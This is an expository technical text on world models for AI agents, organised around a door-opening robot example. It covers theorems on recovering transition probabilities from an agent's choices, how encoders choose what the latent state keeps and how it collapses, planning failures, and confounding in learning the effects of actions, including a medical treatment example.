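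Richens and colleagues conclude from the theorem that an agent must learn how the world changes to succeed at a wide range of long goals, even if it is trained with a model-free method. Building such an agent is therefore harder when its environment is harder to learn. If the environment is too complex or too poorly recorded for anyone to learn to predict it, no method can produce an agent with a guaranteed success rate on these goals.

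### The extraction experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state could lead to at most five next states. They trained ten agents on each amount of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then had each agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, varying the maximum depth from 10 to 600, and recovered the transition probabilities from its choices.

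| Steps of training | Average error, depth 10 | Average error, depth 50 | Average error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The theorem's error bound was uninformative for these agents because, at every depth and after every amount of training, they failed completely on some goals, making their worst-case δ equal to 1. The extraction method still worked because their failure rate was low on average. Its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. This makes the method more promising for real systems, which often do very well on some goals and very badly on others.

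Deeper questions helped little beyond a depth of about 50, probably because the agents had too little data. With 100 combinations of state and action, 500 random steps give an average of five tries at each. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 is typically off by about 0.18 after five tries. After 100 tries it is typically off by about 0.04, which is close to the errors in the table.

A larger reservation is that the agents Richens and colleagues tested were model-based. Each estimated a transition function from its training data and planned with it, although the extraction procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that is known to be there, but not that it can find one in an agent trained without a model, which is the case that would matter most in the dispute with Brooks.

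Richens and colleagues note that the theorem shows that the agent's policy contains information about transition probabilities, but leaves open whether the agent uses that information to plan. For example, a table listing the right action for every history and every goal would determine all the transition probabilities, but an agent could look up an entry without predicting anything. Finding out how a network chooses actions takes other methods, such as probes, which are small predictors trained to read facts out of the network's internal activity.

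The recovered numbers can also describe an agent's beliefs instead of the world. If we assume only that the agent chooses well according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. If a robot's model gives each push a 0.6 chance of working, the procedure returns 0.6. An engineer could compare this figure with how often pushes actually open the door and learn why the robot reaches for the key too late or too soon.

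### Agents that need only the next state

For goals of depth one, the bound has a zero in its denominator and gives no information. Richens and colleagues proved that this is a fact about short-sighted agents, not a weakness in their proof. If an agent chooses perfectly whenever the goal has to be met in the very next state, no procedure can extract even a rough bound on any transition probability from those choices.

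The argument uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice there is optimal, so an agent's choices are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1. A robot told to have the door open at the next step will push it. An observer can conclude that pushing is at least as likely to work as turning the key, but pushing might still succeed only once in a thousand tries.

Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce each result. This ranking is some knowledge of change, but much less than a transition function. Goals of two or three steps don't require much more. At depth three, for a perfect agent and a true transition probability of 0.5, the error bound is 0.5, so the estimate could be anything from 0 to 1.

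### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and can see the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. Less can be learned from an agent's choices when they are random. An agent that tosses a coin on every bet achieves at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices reveal nothing, so the extended theorem requires δ to be below 1/2. Its error bounds are also looser. For P = 0.5 and goals of depth 51, Cifuentes's formula gives an error of at most 0.18 for an agent with δ = 0 and 0.28 for one with δ = 0.4, compared with 0.10 and 0.13 under the original theorem.

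Surprisingly, the same guarantee holds when the agent cannot see the state. Suppose someone removes the lamp, so that locked and unlocked doors look alike again. A robot can still meet the goal about 25 pushes by pushing, pulling and turning the key at random. Only pushes on an unlocked door count as trials, and there is no time limit, so the robot will eventually make 25 of them without needing to know which pushes counted. It needs skill only for its first move, when it has to know which side of the bet is more likely to win.

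Cifuentes points out that the result depends heavily on how the goals are stated. They refer to the door's true state, so the robot can achieve one without noticing. If they referred only to what the robot observes, the result could fail. In the extreme case where all states look the same, the best behaviour doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from that behaviour. More generally, two environments that give an agent the same experience also give it the same chance of meeting any goal about its observations. Such goals can never require it to know more than the interface that Rosas and colleagues study. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions one could still recover. A penalty for slowness might also make the result fail, because wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy.

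The third extension makes the goals more natural. The bet on 25 pushes covers every order of successes and failures, about 34 million sequences. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough, for example "get a certain number of openings in a row, or get one failure". With a true probability of 0.9, a robot prefers trying for 21 openings in a row (probability 0.109) to trying for a single failure (0.1), but prefers the single failure to 22 openings in a row (0.098). These two choices show that the true probability is between 0.897 and 0.901. For agents that don't randomise, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. A choice between two courses of action is an ordinary thing to ask of an agent, so the result partly answers the objection that the goals are artificial.

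### New environments

So far the goals have varied while the environment has stayed the same. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) keep the goal fixed and change the environment instead. The agent is told what has changed and is expected to choose well without further training. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out what has changed, so they have to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

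Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal network, a diagram of which variables directly affect which, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. A change is either an intervention, which overwrites one variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a certain value or reversing it, or a mixture, in which each of several interventions occurs with some probability. They prove that if an agent is optimal under all such changes, its choices determine the whole causal network of the variables that affect its success, including variables it never observes. The proof again uses switching points, which here are the mixtures at which the agent's decision flips.

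The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases in which, for example, a variable changes the spread of outcomes but not their average. If the agent is only nearly optimal, one can recover an approximate network, which may miss weak causal links. When the agent's shortfall is small, the network's error grows in proportion to it. Conversely, an accurate causal network is enough to work out good decisions after any of these changes.

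The lamp beside the door shows why this takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. In one building the key moves the bolt, and the bolt switches the lamp. In another the key switches the lamp, and a light sensor moves the bolt. Either way, each turn of the key moves the bolt and switches the lamp within the same step, so the robot's transition function is identical in the two buildings. The robot can therefore achieve any goal that is possible by pushing, pulling and turning the key, even if it doesn't know how the lamp is wired.

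Suppose an electrician forces every lamp on and tells the robot. In the first building the locks stay as they were, and a door with a lit lamp is locked with probability one half. In the second building every door is locked. The robot needs to know whether the lock controls the lamp or the lamp controls the lock, and neither its transition function nor any record of locks and lamps before the change contains the answer. Richens and colleagues use an abstract version of this argument to show that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. In this example, the two would require the same knowledge if the robot could switch the lamps directly, because its transition function would then have to include the effect on the bolts. A transition function contains causal knowledge about the agent's own actions, but can lack it for changes made by anything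 else.

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only decisions that don't themselves affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a report that a door is locked, so it doesn't apply to a robot that pushes things. They expect it to extend to such cases but haven't proved it. The theorem also assumes that the agent can cope with every intervention of the relevant kind on every variable. An agent that copes with only a few changes needs only part of the causal network. An agent also can't learn the network from data that don't determine it, for instance when a hidden cause affects both the actions and their results.

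### When a mapping from states to actions is enough

A designer can decide what an agent needs by asking what will vary once training is over.

| What varies | What the agent needs to know | At the door |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one goal in a stable environment | Which action to take, given what it has observed | Push, turn the key, push again |
| The goal, when only the next state matters | Which action is most likely to produce each result | Push to open, turn the key to lock |
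| The task, which the agent learns only after gathering information | How likely each present state is | Remember that a push has failed |
| The goal, over many steps | The transition probabilities, more exactly as the goals get longer | Judge whether 22 openings in a row are likelier than one failure |
| The environment, without retraining | How its parts affect one another | Know whether the bolt works the lamp or the lamp works the bolt |

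A long task doesn't by itself require a model. A robot can follow a fixed route through an office all day using a mapping from what it sees to what it does, because the same few choices recur and training can settle each one separately. Much the same is true of a program that files the same expense form every week on an unchanging website. But a program that must book whatever trip its user describes may have to decide whether to reserve a hotel before the flight is confirmed, which depends on how likely the flight is to fall through, what cancelling costs, and what this user wants. Training can't cover such requests one at a time, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, as Cifuentes notes.

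The table lists the information an agent needs but doesn't determine how to build the agent. For many long goals, a designer can train a policy directly, and the policy learns the transition probabilities implicitly. The agent then doesn't spend time planning at each decision. The advantages of a separate world model are that engineers can inspect it and compare its predictions with what happens, and a planner can apply it to a new goal without further training.

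The theorem on many goals assumes that the agent can always return to any state, so it doesn't cover irreversible actions, which may include sending a payment or deleting a file. With such actions, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a competent agent has learned the transition probabilities. But the practical case for a model of change is stronger, because the agent can't find out what the action does by trying it first.

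## Choosing what the state should contain

An agent's model of change needs a state to predict. The door's three states came from a table that a person wrote. A robot with a camera starts from an image, and its designer has to decide what information from the image the latent state should keep. Bisimulation would determine what to keep, but only if the designer already knew the transition probabilities. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that a good state keeps what its use requires and drops what interferes, so keeping more is not better in itself. A state that works well for video prediction may therefore work poorly for control.

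Suppose the lamp is back beside the door, lit whenever the door is locked. The camera image now contains everything the robot needs, but the lamp may cover only 25 of the 65,536 pixels in a 256-by-256 image. Whether the latent state includes the lamp's status depends on how the encoder was trained.

### What each kind of training keeps

The simplest choice is to use the pixels as the state. This keeps everything the camera recorded, but the world model has to predict wood grain, shadows and passers-by along with the lamp.

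An encoder can instead learn to compress images so that a second network, the decoder, can rebuild them. The best-known encoders of this type are variational autoencoders (VAEs). The simplest form of training adds up the squared error in every pixel. If the encoder drops the lamp, the decoder minimizes its expected error by drawing a lamp of medium brightness. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this gives a squared error of 25 × 0.5² = 6.25 over the lamp's 25 pixels. An error of 0.01 in every pixel of the image gives 6.55. Training therefore penalizes losing the lamp less than making the whole picture one per cent too dark, even though the lamp determines what a push will do. Many autoencoders add terms for texture and overall likeness, but those also score the picture on how it looks.

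Other encoders learn to recognise or describe what an image shows. SigLIP 2 learned by matching images to captions. This training favours details that help tell captions apart, and does little to preserve a door's exact angle, which captions seldom mention. DINOv2 learned from images alone, largely by producing matching features for different crops of the same picture. This favours objects and their parts over lighting and exact colour. Researchers call both sets of features "semantic", though only SigLIP 2's training involved words.

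V-JEPA 2.1 learned mainly from video. During training, the network predicts the features of a hidden part of a clip from the rest, which favours regular motion over flicker and noise. Ordinary video has no record of actions, so this training doesn't separate the changes an agent can cause from those that happen on their own.

Inverse dynamics training adds a network that predicts the recorded action from the latent states before and after it. The encoder must therefore keep the information needed to identify that action.

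### How every observation can collapse to one vector

A designer can take a finished encoder and train only the world model, or train the two together. Joint training lets the encoder adapt to the environment. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, the encoder f and the world model g learn by reducing the error in predicted latent states:

L_forward = average of ‖ g(f(o), a) − f(o′) ‖²

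Here o and o′ are successive observations and a is the action between them. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) points out that a useless solution can reduce this error to zero. In this solution, known as representation collapse, f turns every image into the same vector and g always outputs that vector.

Training an encoder to reduce prediction error can lead it to give different states the same vector. Suppose a push on an unlocked door opens it nine times in ten, and the vectors for "closed" and "open" are a distance D apart. The best single prediction lies nine tenths of the way from "closed" to "open", and its average squared error is 0.09D². The world model can do no better because the outcome is random, but the encoder can still lower the error by shrinking D. The error reaches zero at D = 0, where open and closed doors have the same vector.

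Designers have several defences. They can freeze the encoder, compare predictions with the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder that isn't trained on the prediction error, or penalise vectors that bunch together. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA from 2026 that many later experiments build on, penalises vectors for departing from a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

Such penalties keep the vectors apart but don't determine which differences separate them. An encoder could satisfy the Gaussian penalty by encoding irrelevant details such as the wallpaper. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) uses the term "static collapse" for this sort of failure, in which a statistical penalty doesn't preserve the differences between states that are needed for control. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) shows that a penalty on low variance may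 not prevent even total collapse, because collapsing can reduce the prediction error by more than it increases the penalty. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) addresses a partial form of collapse, in which the encoder selectively loses information about what causes change.

### Frozen features with learned dynamics

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoided collapse by keeping its encoder, DINOv2, frozen. It trained a transition model to predict DINOv2's features from recent features and actions, which added a model of change to a semantic representation. DINOv2 alone can represent where a block is in an image. With the transition model, a planner could also predict the features that would follow from different pushes and compare them with the features of a goal image. The method needed no rewards or expert demonstrations.

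The planner reached its goal in 98% of trials in a maze, 96% in a room divided by a wall with a door, 92% with a simulated robot arm and 90% in a block-pushing task. DreamerV3, trained on the same data, succeeded in 100% of trials in both the maze and the divided room, but only 64% with the arm and 30% in the block-pushing task. Dreamer systems normally learn from rewards, which the data lacked, so the comparison puts DreamerV3 at a disadvantage.

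DINO encoders produce one vector for each patch of an image and one summary vector for the whole. When Zhou and colleagues used only the summary vector, success stayed at 96% in the maze but fell to 58% with the wall, 60% with the arm and 44% with the block. A network trained to classify photographs scored 98%, 12%, 6% and 20% on the same four tasks. They attribute the drops to a single vector losing the spatial detail needed for handling objects. The patch vectors also contain far more numbers than the summary, which may account for part of the gap.

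Planning with a large state is slow. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports that DINO-WM took 4.5 seconds to score 512 candidate action sequences, while LeWorldModel, whose state is a single vector of 192 numbers, scored 1,024 in 0.035 seconds. The paper's benchmark table also lists DINO-WM at 74% on the block-pushing task, and 92% when the state includes the agent's readings of its own position. Some of what a planner needs may be easier to measure directly than to extract from an image.

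A world model with a frozen encoder still has to learn how the environment changes from its training data. DINO-WM's success rate fell to 34% with block shapes that were absent from training. An encoder can represent an unfamiliar shape well without encoding any information about how it will slide.

### Comparing encoders on robot recordings

In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to recordings of real robots. They trained the same transition model six times on about 60,000 demonstrations by one type of robot arm, each time using the frozen features of a different encoder. The data, action inputs and training schedule were the same in every run. The transition model is a diffusion model, which makes a prediction by starting from noise and removing it in steps.

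They then ran a fixed robot policy, OpenVLA, inside each learned model. The policy chose an action, the model generated the next image, and the cycle repeated for 50 steps. The policy attempted each of 20 tasks eight times. Two vision-language models rated the resulting videos, and an attempt counted as a success only if both rated it successful.

The planning test used real stretches of video. It searched for the actions whose predicted features best matched what followed in the video, and measured planning error as the distance between those actions and the real ones. A third test trained an inverse dynamics network on the features of real frames and measured how well its output correlated with the actions taken.

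| Encoder | Training | Policy success, small model | Policy success, large model | Four-step planning error, small model | Action recovery, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Rebuild images | 0.169 | 0.350 | 0.612 | 0.507 |
| VA-VAE | Rebuild images, with features aligned to a recognition model's | 0.175 | not tested | 0.543 | 0.549 |
| Cosmos | Rebuild images | 0.244 | 0.406 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
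| Web-DINO | Match views of the same image | 0.212 | 0.325 | 0.474 | 0.820 |
| SigLIP 2 | Match images and captions | 0.325 | 0.356 | 0.523 | 0.772 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Predict hidden parts of video | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.424 | 0.829 |

With the small transition model, the three semantic encoders beat the three reconstruction encoders by an average of 9.8 percentage points in policy success (95% interval 2.5 to 17.7). The label "semantic" is only a loose explanation for this gap, because V-JEPA 2.1, which had the highest policy success overall, learned from video without captions, and Web-DINO, a semantic encoder, did worse than Cosmos, a reconstruction encoder.

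The larger transition model removed most of the difference between the encoders. Cosmos performed best and the VAE matched V-JEPA 2.1, which Nilaksh and colleagues attribute to the policy receiving better images. The semantic encoders still had lower one-step planning errors, at 0.087 to 0.093, compared with 0.120 for the VAE and 0.132 for Cosmos. A larger model can apparently compensate for a poor state more easily when generating future images than when inferring the action that led to them.

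A higher success rate also may not mean a better model. If OpenVLA would fail at a task on a real robot, an accurate model should show it failing. OpenVLA ran only inside learned simulations, so a high success rate could come from an accurate model or from one that makes tasks too easy. The raters also disagreed on hard tasks. In one set of eight attempts to pour almonds into a pot, one rater counted eight successes and the other counted two.

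The planning errors don't depend on the raters, but each search started from the true actions. A low error therefore shows that the model kept the search close to those actions, which is easier than guiding it there from a different starting point.

Action recovery from real frames is the cleanest evidence, because it involves no raters and no generated video. It shows that an action's effect is easier to recover from semantic features than from reconstruction features. It does not show that training for meaning is the cause, because the encoders also differ in size and training data. The semantic encoders have 304 to 428 million parameters, while the reconstruction encoders have 28 to 34 million.

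Models built on reconstruction features tended to generate videos with sharp scenes but the wrong objects or outcomes, while those built on semantic features followed the task but got the geometry wrong, for instance by opening a drawer too little. Compressing the state can make it easier to generate but worse for choosing actions. Reducing each patch from 1,024 numbers to 96 raised Web-DINO's policy success from 0.212 to 0.300, but it also raised V-JEPA 2.1's four-step planning error from 0.424 to 0.548.

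### Keeping what actions change

Ivashkov and colleagues train the encoder from scratch and rely on inverse dynamics alone to prevent collapse. Their loss adds a second term, with a weight λ, in which a network h estimates the action:

L = L_forward + λ · average of ‖ h(f(o), f(o′)) − a ‖²

If the encoder collapses, h receives the same input every time, so the best it can do is output the average action. It can achieve a lower error only if the latent states contain information about the action.

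In a test with moving dots, this training also removed information about motion that the actions didn't control. When the action moved one dot and a second dot moved at random, the latent states varied in essentially two directions, matching the two coordinates of the controlled dot. When both dots were controlled separately, the states varied in four directions. In planning tests, the method performed about as well as the Gaussian penalty on three two-dimensional tasks. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for the Gaussian penalty.

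The filtering can also remove useful information. In a block-pushing task, a linear probe recovered the block's orientation with an R² of 0.66, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.93 under the Gaussian penalty. This is probably because the action can usually be inferred from the pusher's movement alone.

In the door example, the encoder could discard whether the door is open, even though opening it is the goal. Suppose all the robot's recordings end when the door opens. At a closed door, turning the key always changes the lamp and pushing never does, so the lamp alone reveals the action. The lamp's next state is also certain once the action is known, whereas the result of a push is not. An encoder that kept the lamp and dropped the door would therefore reduce both terms of the loss to zero, and one that also kept the door would not. The encoder with zero loss would give an open door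 the same latent state as a closed, unlocked one.

Ivashkov and colleagues accept that their method may discard information that a later task needs, and regard this as a feature. They also note that different actions can have the same visible effect, and that an encoder working from single frames misses speed. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) observes that several action sequences can produce the same overall change, so looking further ahead makes it harder to tell which actions were taken. For example, turning the key twice in a locked door leaves it in the same state as pushing the door twice. The paper addresses this by training on the net change in the robot's joint angles, which the first and last states determine.

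*Representation World Model* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) drops forward prediction. The system draws a straight line in latent space from the current observation to the goal and divides it into steps. Training shapes the encoder so that an inverse dynamics network can infer the right action from each step. Success rates on four simulated tasks ranged from 95% to 100%. Their average was higher than the published figures for DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, though those came from separate tests. The system has no component that predicts what an arbitrary action would do, so despite its name it is not a world model in the sense used here, and its results suggest that these tasks don't require one.

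### Whether exploration yields spatial meaning

Both terms of the inverse dynamics loss concern change, but the resulting states also encoded where things were. In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, Fang (2026) studied how much spatial meaning arises from exploration alone. An agent moved at random through a small, empty grid world, and an encoder and transition model learned from its observations without words or rewards.

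A linear probe then recovered which of four directions the agent was facing with 64.7% accuracy. Chance is 25%, but an encoder with random weights gave 54.7%, so training accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement over chance. Position was only weakly recoverable, with an average R² of about 0.30 for the vertical coordinate.

When Fang strengthened a penalty that pulls latent states towards a fixed Gaussian, the encoder mapped every observation to the same vector and direction accuracy fell to 27%. Prediction and spatial meaning failed together, which Fang takes as evidence that both depend on the geometry of the environment. Fang acknowledges another obvious explanation, which is that a collapsed encoder loses all information, so any two abilities would fail together. The version with a weak penalty may also be at risk of collapse, because the average distance between its latent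 states shrank by 93% during training and nothing in the loss function rewards keeping different observations apart.

In a world of four rooms joined by narrow doorways, accuracy never exceeded 30%. The agent took less than 3% of its steps outside the first room, so the encoder had little data from the other rooms. Exploration can give a state some spatial meaning without language, but on this evidence the effect is modest and depends on how much of the environment the agent reaches.

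### States that predict well but plan badly

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) gives one reason why a world model with low prediction error can still mislead a planner. The model is trained to predict what happened after the recorded actions, but planning requires it to correctly rank what would happen after many different actions, most of which nobody took.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, traced one such failure to how the planner measured distance to the goal. A reproduction of LeWorldModel, planning in a simple world of two rooms, reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The planner preferred actions whose predicted latent state was closest to the goal's. A linear probe recovered the agent's position from the latent state almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99. However, distance in latent space stopped growing once two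 positions were about 80 units apart and shrank slightly beyond 120, so moving away from a distant goal could improve the planner's score. When Singh replaced that distance with a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal, without changing the encoder or world model, success at 100 steps rose to 98%. In this small environment, the latent state already contained the information the planner needed.

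Retraining the state can help too. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li and colleagues trained LeWorldModel to predict several steps ahead and to estimate whether one state can be reached from another within a given number of steps. On a task with a wall, success rose from 52.8% to 74.8% with the original planner, and to 83.6% when the planner also used the reachability estimate. A perfect predictor would not have been enough by itself. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the learned model with the real simulator, and planning still failed when the target was beyond the five steps the planner looked ahead.

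### Signs of an inadequate state

When an agent fails, an engineer can check whether the state is at fault before replacing the encoder.

| Sign | Check | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error is tiny, but plans are no better than random | Measure the distances between the latent states of different observations | If they are near zero, the encoder has collapsed |
| Latent states are well spread, but the agent treats different situations alike | Change only the lamp, then only the background, and compare how far the latent state moves | If only the background moves it, the encoder keeps the wrong differences |
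| Predictions settle on averages | Give the model earlier observations and actions as well | If predictions improve, the state lacks memory |
| Different actions lead to nearly the same prediction | Try to recover the action from real latent states, then from predicted ones | If the first attempt fails, suspect the encoder; if only the second fails, suspect the transition model |
| Objects are right but positions are wrong | Probe for exact positions and angles, and compare patch features with a single vector | If patches do better, the state has lost spatial detail |
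| Probes recover everything the task needs, but planning fails | Keep the state and change how the planner scores it, then try nearer goals | If either helps, the state may be adequate |

A probe needs an untrained encoder as a baseline, because in Fang's experiment a probe on an encoder with random weights achieved most of the above-chance accuracy. Even a high score shows only that the state contains a fact. The planner may still be unable to use it.

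Changing the image encoder can't make up for a lack of memory. If a door has no lamp to show whether it is locked, the agent can't tell from a single picture, so the state has to include the results of earlier pushes. Kim recommends testing memory with objects that pass out of view, places that the agent revisits, and cues that appear long before they matter.

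## Learning how actions change the state

Once the state has been chosen, a world model still has to learn the transition function, P(s′ | s, a), from records of what happened. The component that learns it is usually called a transition model. Each training example must include the history h of what the agent has observed and done, the action a that it took next, and the observation o′ that followed. A photograph of an open door can help train an encoder but not a transition model, because it doesn't show what came before or what anyone did.

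### Training on one step

The standard method, as Zhu sets it out, adjusts the model to maximise the total log probability it gives to the observations that actually followed:

Σ log P̂(o′ | h, a)

Suppose the lamp beside the door is working, and the records contain 100 pushes on unlocked doors, of which 90 opened the door. If the model gives opening a probability of p, its average loss is −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p). This is 0.55 at p = 0.6 and reaches its minimum, 0.33, at p = 0.9. At p = 1 the loss is infinite, because the model gave zero probability to the ten failed pushes. Since even a perfect model has a loss of 0.33 here, a loss above zero may come from chance in the environment rather than a fault in the model.

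A model that predicts a single next image and minimises its squared error does poorly when several outcomes are possible, because its best prediction is their average. If a door might end up open or closed, the model predicts a faint closed door showing through an open one, which matches neither outcome. Designers avoid this by making the model output a probability distribution, or by using a diffusion model, which can generate a different outcome each time it runs.

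A probability of 0.9 doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. After 10 pushes, an estimate like this is typically off by about 0.09, and after 1,000 pushes by about 0.01. More records reduce this error but not the door's one-in-ten chance of sticking. Engineers often train several models on different samples of the records and treat disagreement between them as a sign of too little data.

### Hidden state and longer sequences

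Without the lamp, the robot has to infer whether the door is locked. An agent that knows the transition function can do this in two steps. It applies the transition function to its current beliefs b, then rescales the result by how well each state fits the new observation:

b⁻(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), then b′(s′) ∝ P(o′ | s′) b⁻(s′)

For one failed push, these two steps give the familiar 10/11 chance that the door is locked.

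A learned model usually tracks a latent state instead of a list of possible states. A recurrent encoder updates this latent state from its previous value, the last action and the new observation. A network whose latent state records a failed push can give the next push a 0.08 probability of working, compared with 0.45 if the failure isn't recorded. Training on prediction alone, without labels for the lock's state, therefore favours recording the failure.

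Many video generators have no running state of this kind. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that they work from a window of past frames, which takes more memory and computation as the video gets longer. If the failed push is no longer in the window, the prediction goes back to 0.45.

One-step training always starts from a real history, but in a rollout the model's own predictions become its inputs. A small error can produce an input unlike anything in the records, and the next prediction may then be much worse. Designers can prepare the model for this by running it for k steps during training, feeding its predictions back in, and adding up the errors against the recorded latent states:

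L = Σ ‖ ẑ(t + i) − z(t + i) ‖², for i = 1 to k

This is harder when outcomes are random. If the model samples "the door stays shut" but in the recording the door opened and someone walked through, the rest of the recording no longer matches the sampled sequence. Training the model on that mismatch would teach it that people walk through closed doors. The Dreamer systems avoid this by having the encoder compute a latent state at each step using the new observation from the recording. The transition model learns to predict that latent state without seeing the observation.

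### What video can teach without actions

Video is plentiful, but little of it comes with a record of the actions taken. A model can learn from video alone by predicting each frame from the earlier ones, but its predictions average over whatever the people in the footage did. Suppose people in a corridor push one unlocked door in three and walk past the rest. The model gives an unlocked door a 0.3 chance of opening next. That is correct for the footage, but to choose an action the robot needs a separate probability for each option, which is 0.9 if it pushes and 0 if it doesn't.

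Such a model can still learn how a door swings, that objects persist when hidden, and that unsupported things fall. Zhu notes that this knowledge may reduce the amount of action-labelled data needed later. But it can be hard to tell how much a video model has learned about causes. Wang and colleagues point out that when an apple falls in a generated video, the model may have captured the scene's physics or may just be following a text prompt that mentioned falling.

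An inverse dynamics model trained on a small set of labelled recordings can guess the missing actions in unlabelled video. This works only when the video shows some sign of the action. If the camera shows the door but not the person, a push on a locked door looks the same as no push.

Genie, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, learned from about 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games, with no record of which buttons the players pressed. During training, an encoder received the earlier frames and the next frame and selected one of eight codes, called latent actions. A decoder then reconstructed the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. A choice among eight codes carries only three bits, too few to describe an image, so the encoder learned to use the code for the most useful information missing from the earlier frames, such as whether the character jumped or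 moved left. After training, a person could choose a code at each step and the model would generate the next frame.

Later in 2024, Genie 2 generated three-dimensional scenes that a user could explore with a keyboard and mouse, and in 2025 Genie 3 did so in real time for several minutes. Latent actions are also used in other fields. In *Medical world models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a model of cataract surgery that infers basic actions from the motion between frames of unlabelled video and uses them to predict what comes next. They consider it a borderline case of a world model for planning because it infers actions rather than comparing possible ones.

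A latent action represents whatever couldn't be predicted from the earlier frames, which can include chance outcomes as well as people's choices. In footage of people pushing unlocked doors, the most useful pair of codes would be one for "the door opens" and one for "the door stays shut". A planner could pick the first code and expect the door to open every time, but the robot can only push the door. An engineer would need some labelled recordings to learn that pushing an unlocked door produces the first code nine times in ten.

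### Seeing a push and making one

A world model can learn the wrong effect of an action even from records with correct action labels. Suppose the building's staff can tell whether a door is locked, but this isn't visible in the robot's camera images, and the staff push only unlocked doors. In camera recordings of the staff, pushing a closed door opens it with probability 0.9, and the robot's world model is trained on these recordings. But for a robot that pushes every closed door it meets, the probability is 0.45.

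The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(O | push) is the probability that the door opens, given that someone was observed to push it. P(O | do(push)) is the probability that it opens if something sets the action to "push", whatever would normally have determined it. For a closed door:

P(O | push) = P(U | push) × 0.9 + P(L | push) × 0 = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

P(O | do(push)) = P(U) × 0.9 + P(L) × 0 = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

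Both lines use the same facts about doors and differ only in how they weight locked and unlocked doors. A push by a member of staff is evidence that the door is unlocked, but a push the robot makes without information about the lock is not evidence either way. In Pearl's terms, the lock affects whether staff push, and do(push) removes the link from the lock to the push but keeps the link from the lock to the result.

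This is confounding, and more data of the same kind doesn't fix it. With a million staff records, the model's estimate would converge on 0.9, and testing it on more staff records would give the same figure. The belief update described earlier also fails, because Zhu's derivation assumes that, given the past observations, an action gives no further information about the state in which the agent took it. That assumption holds for a robot that chooses actions using only its own camera images and records those images, but not for the staff, whose choices depended on something the camera didn't capture.

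The most reliable remedy is to randomise the action. If a coin toss decides whether the robot pushes each closed door, half the doors it pushes are locked, and the estimate from the records is 0.45. But randomising takes time and is unacceptable for many actions, such as deleting files or withholding a treatment.

Another remedy is to measure the hidden cause and adjust for it. Suppose a sensor records the lock, and the staff occasionally push a locked door by mistake. Among 1,000 closed doors, half of them locked, they push all 500 unlocked ones, of which 450 open, and 25 locked ones, of which none open. The raw success rate is 450/525, or 0.86. To adjust, an engineer works out the rate for each kind of door and weights it by how common that kind is:

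P(O | do(push)) = 0.5 × 450/500 + 0.5 × 0/25 = 0.45

If the robot will have the sensor too, it should use the separate rates, 0.9 and 0, instead of the average. Either way, the method depends on the 25 times staff pushed a locked door by mistake. Without them, even records from a perfect sensor wouldn't show how often locked doors open when pushed. The engineer could conclude only that the average lies between 0.45, if locked doors never open, and 0.95, if they always do.

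### Learning treatment effects from patient records

In medicine, confounding can make a helpful action look harmful. For example, a drug might raise the chance of recovery from 30% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and doctors give the drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Then 50% of treated patients recover, compared with 70% of untreated patients. A world model trained on these patients' records without information about severity would predict that the drug does harm. Adjusting for severity gives recovery rates of 65% with the drug and 55% without it.

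Liu and colleagues list other hidden causes of treatment besides severity, including clinicians' judgement, access to care, hospital protocols and patients' preferences. A model trained naively on patient records may learn how clinicians treated particular patients rather than how those patients would have fared under other treatments. The records also mix disease with the process of care. A patient whom nurses check every hour has more recorded abnormalities than an equally ill patient checked twice a day.

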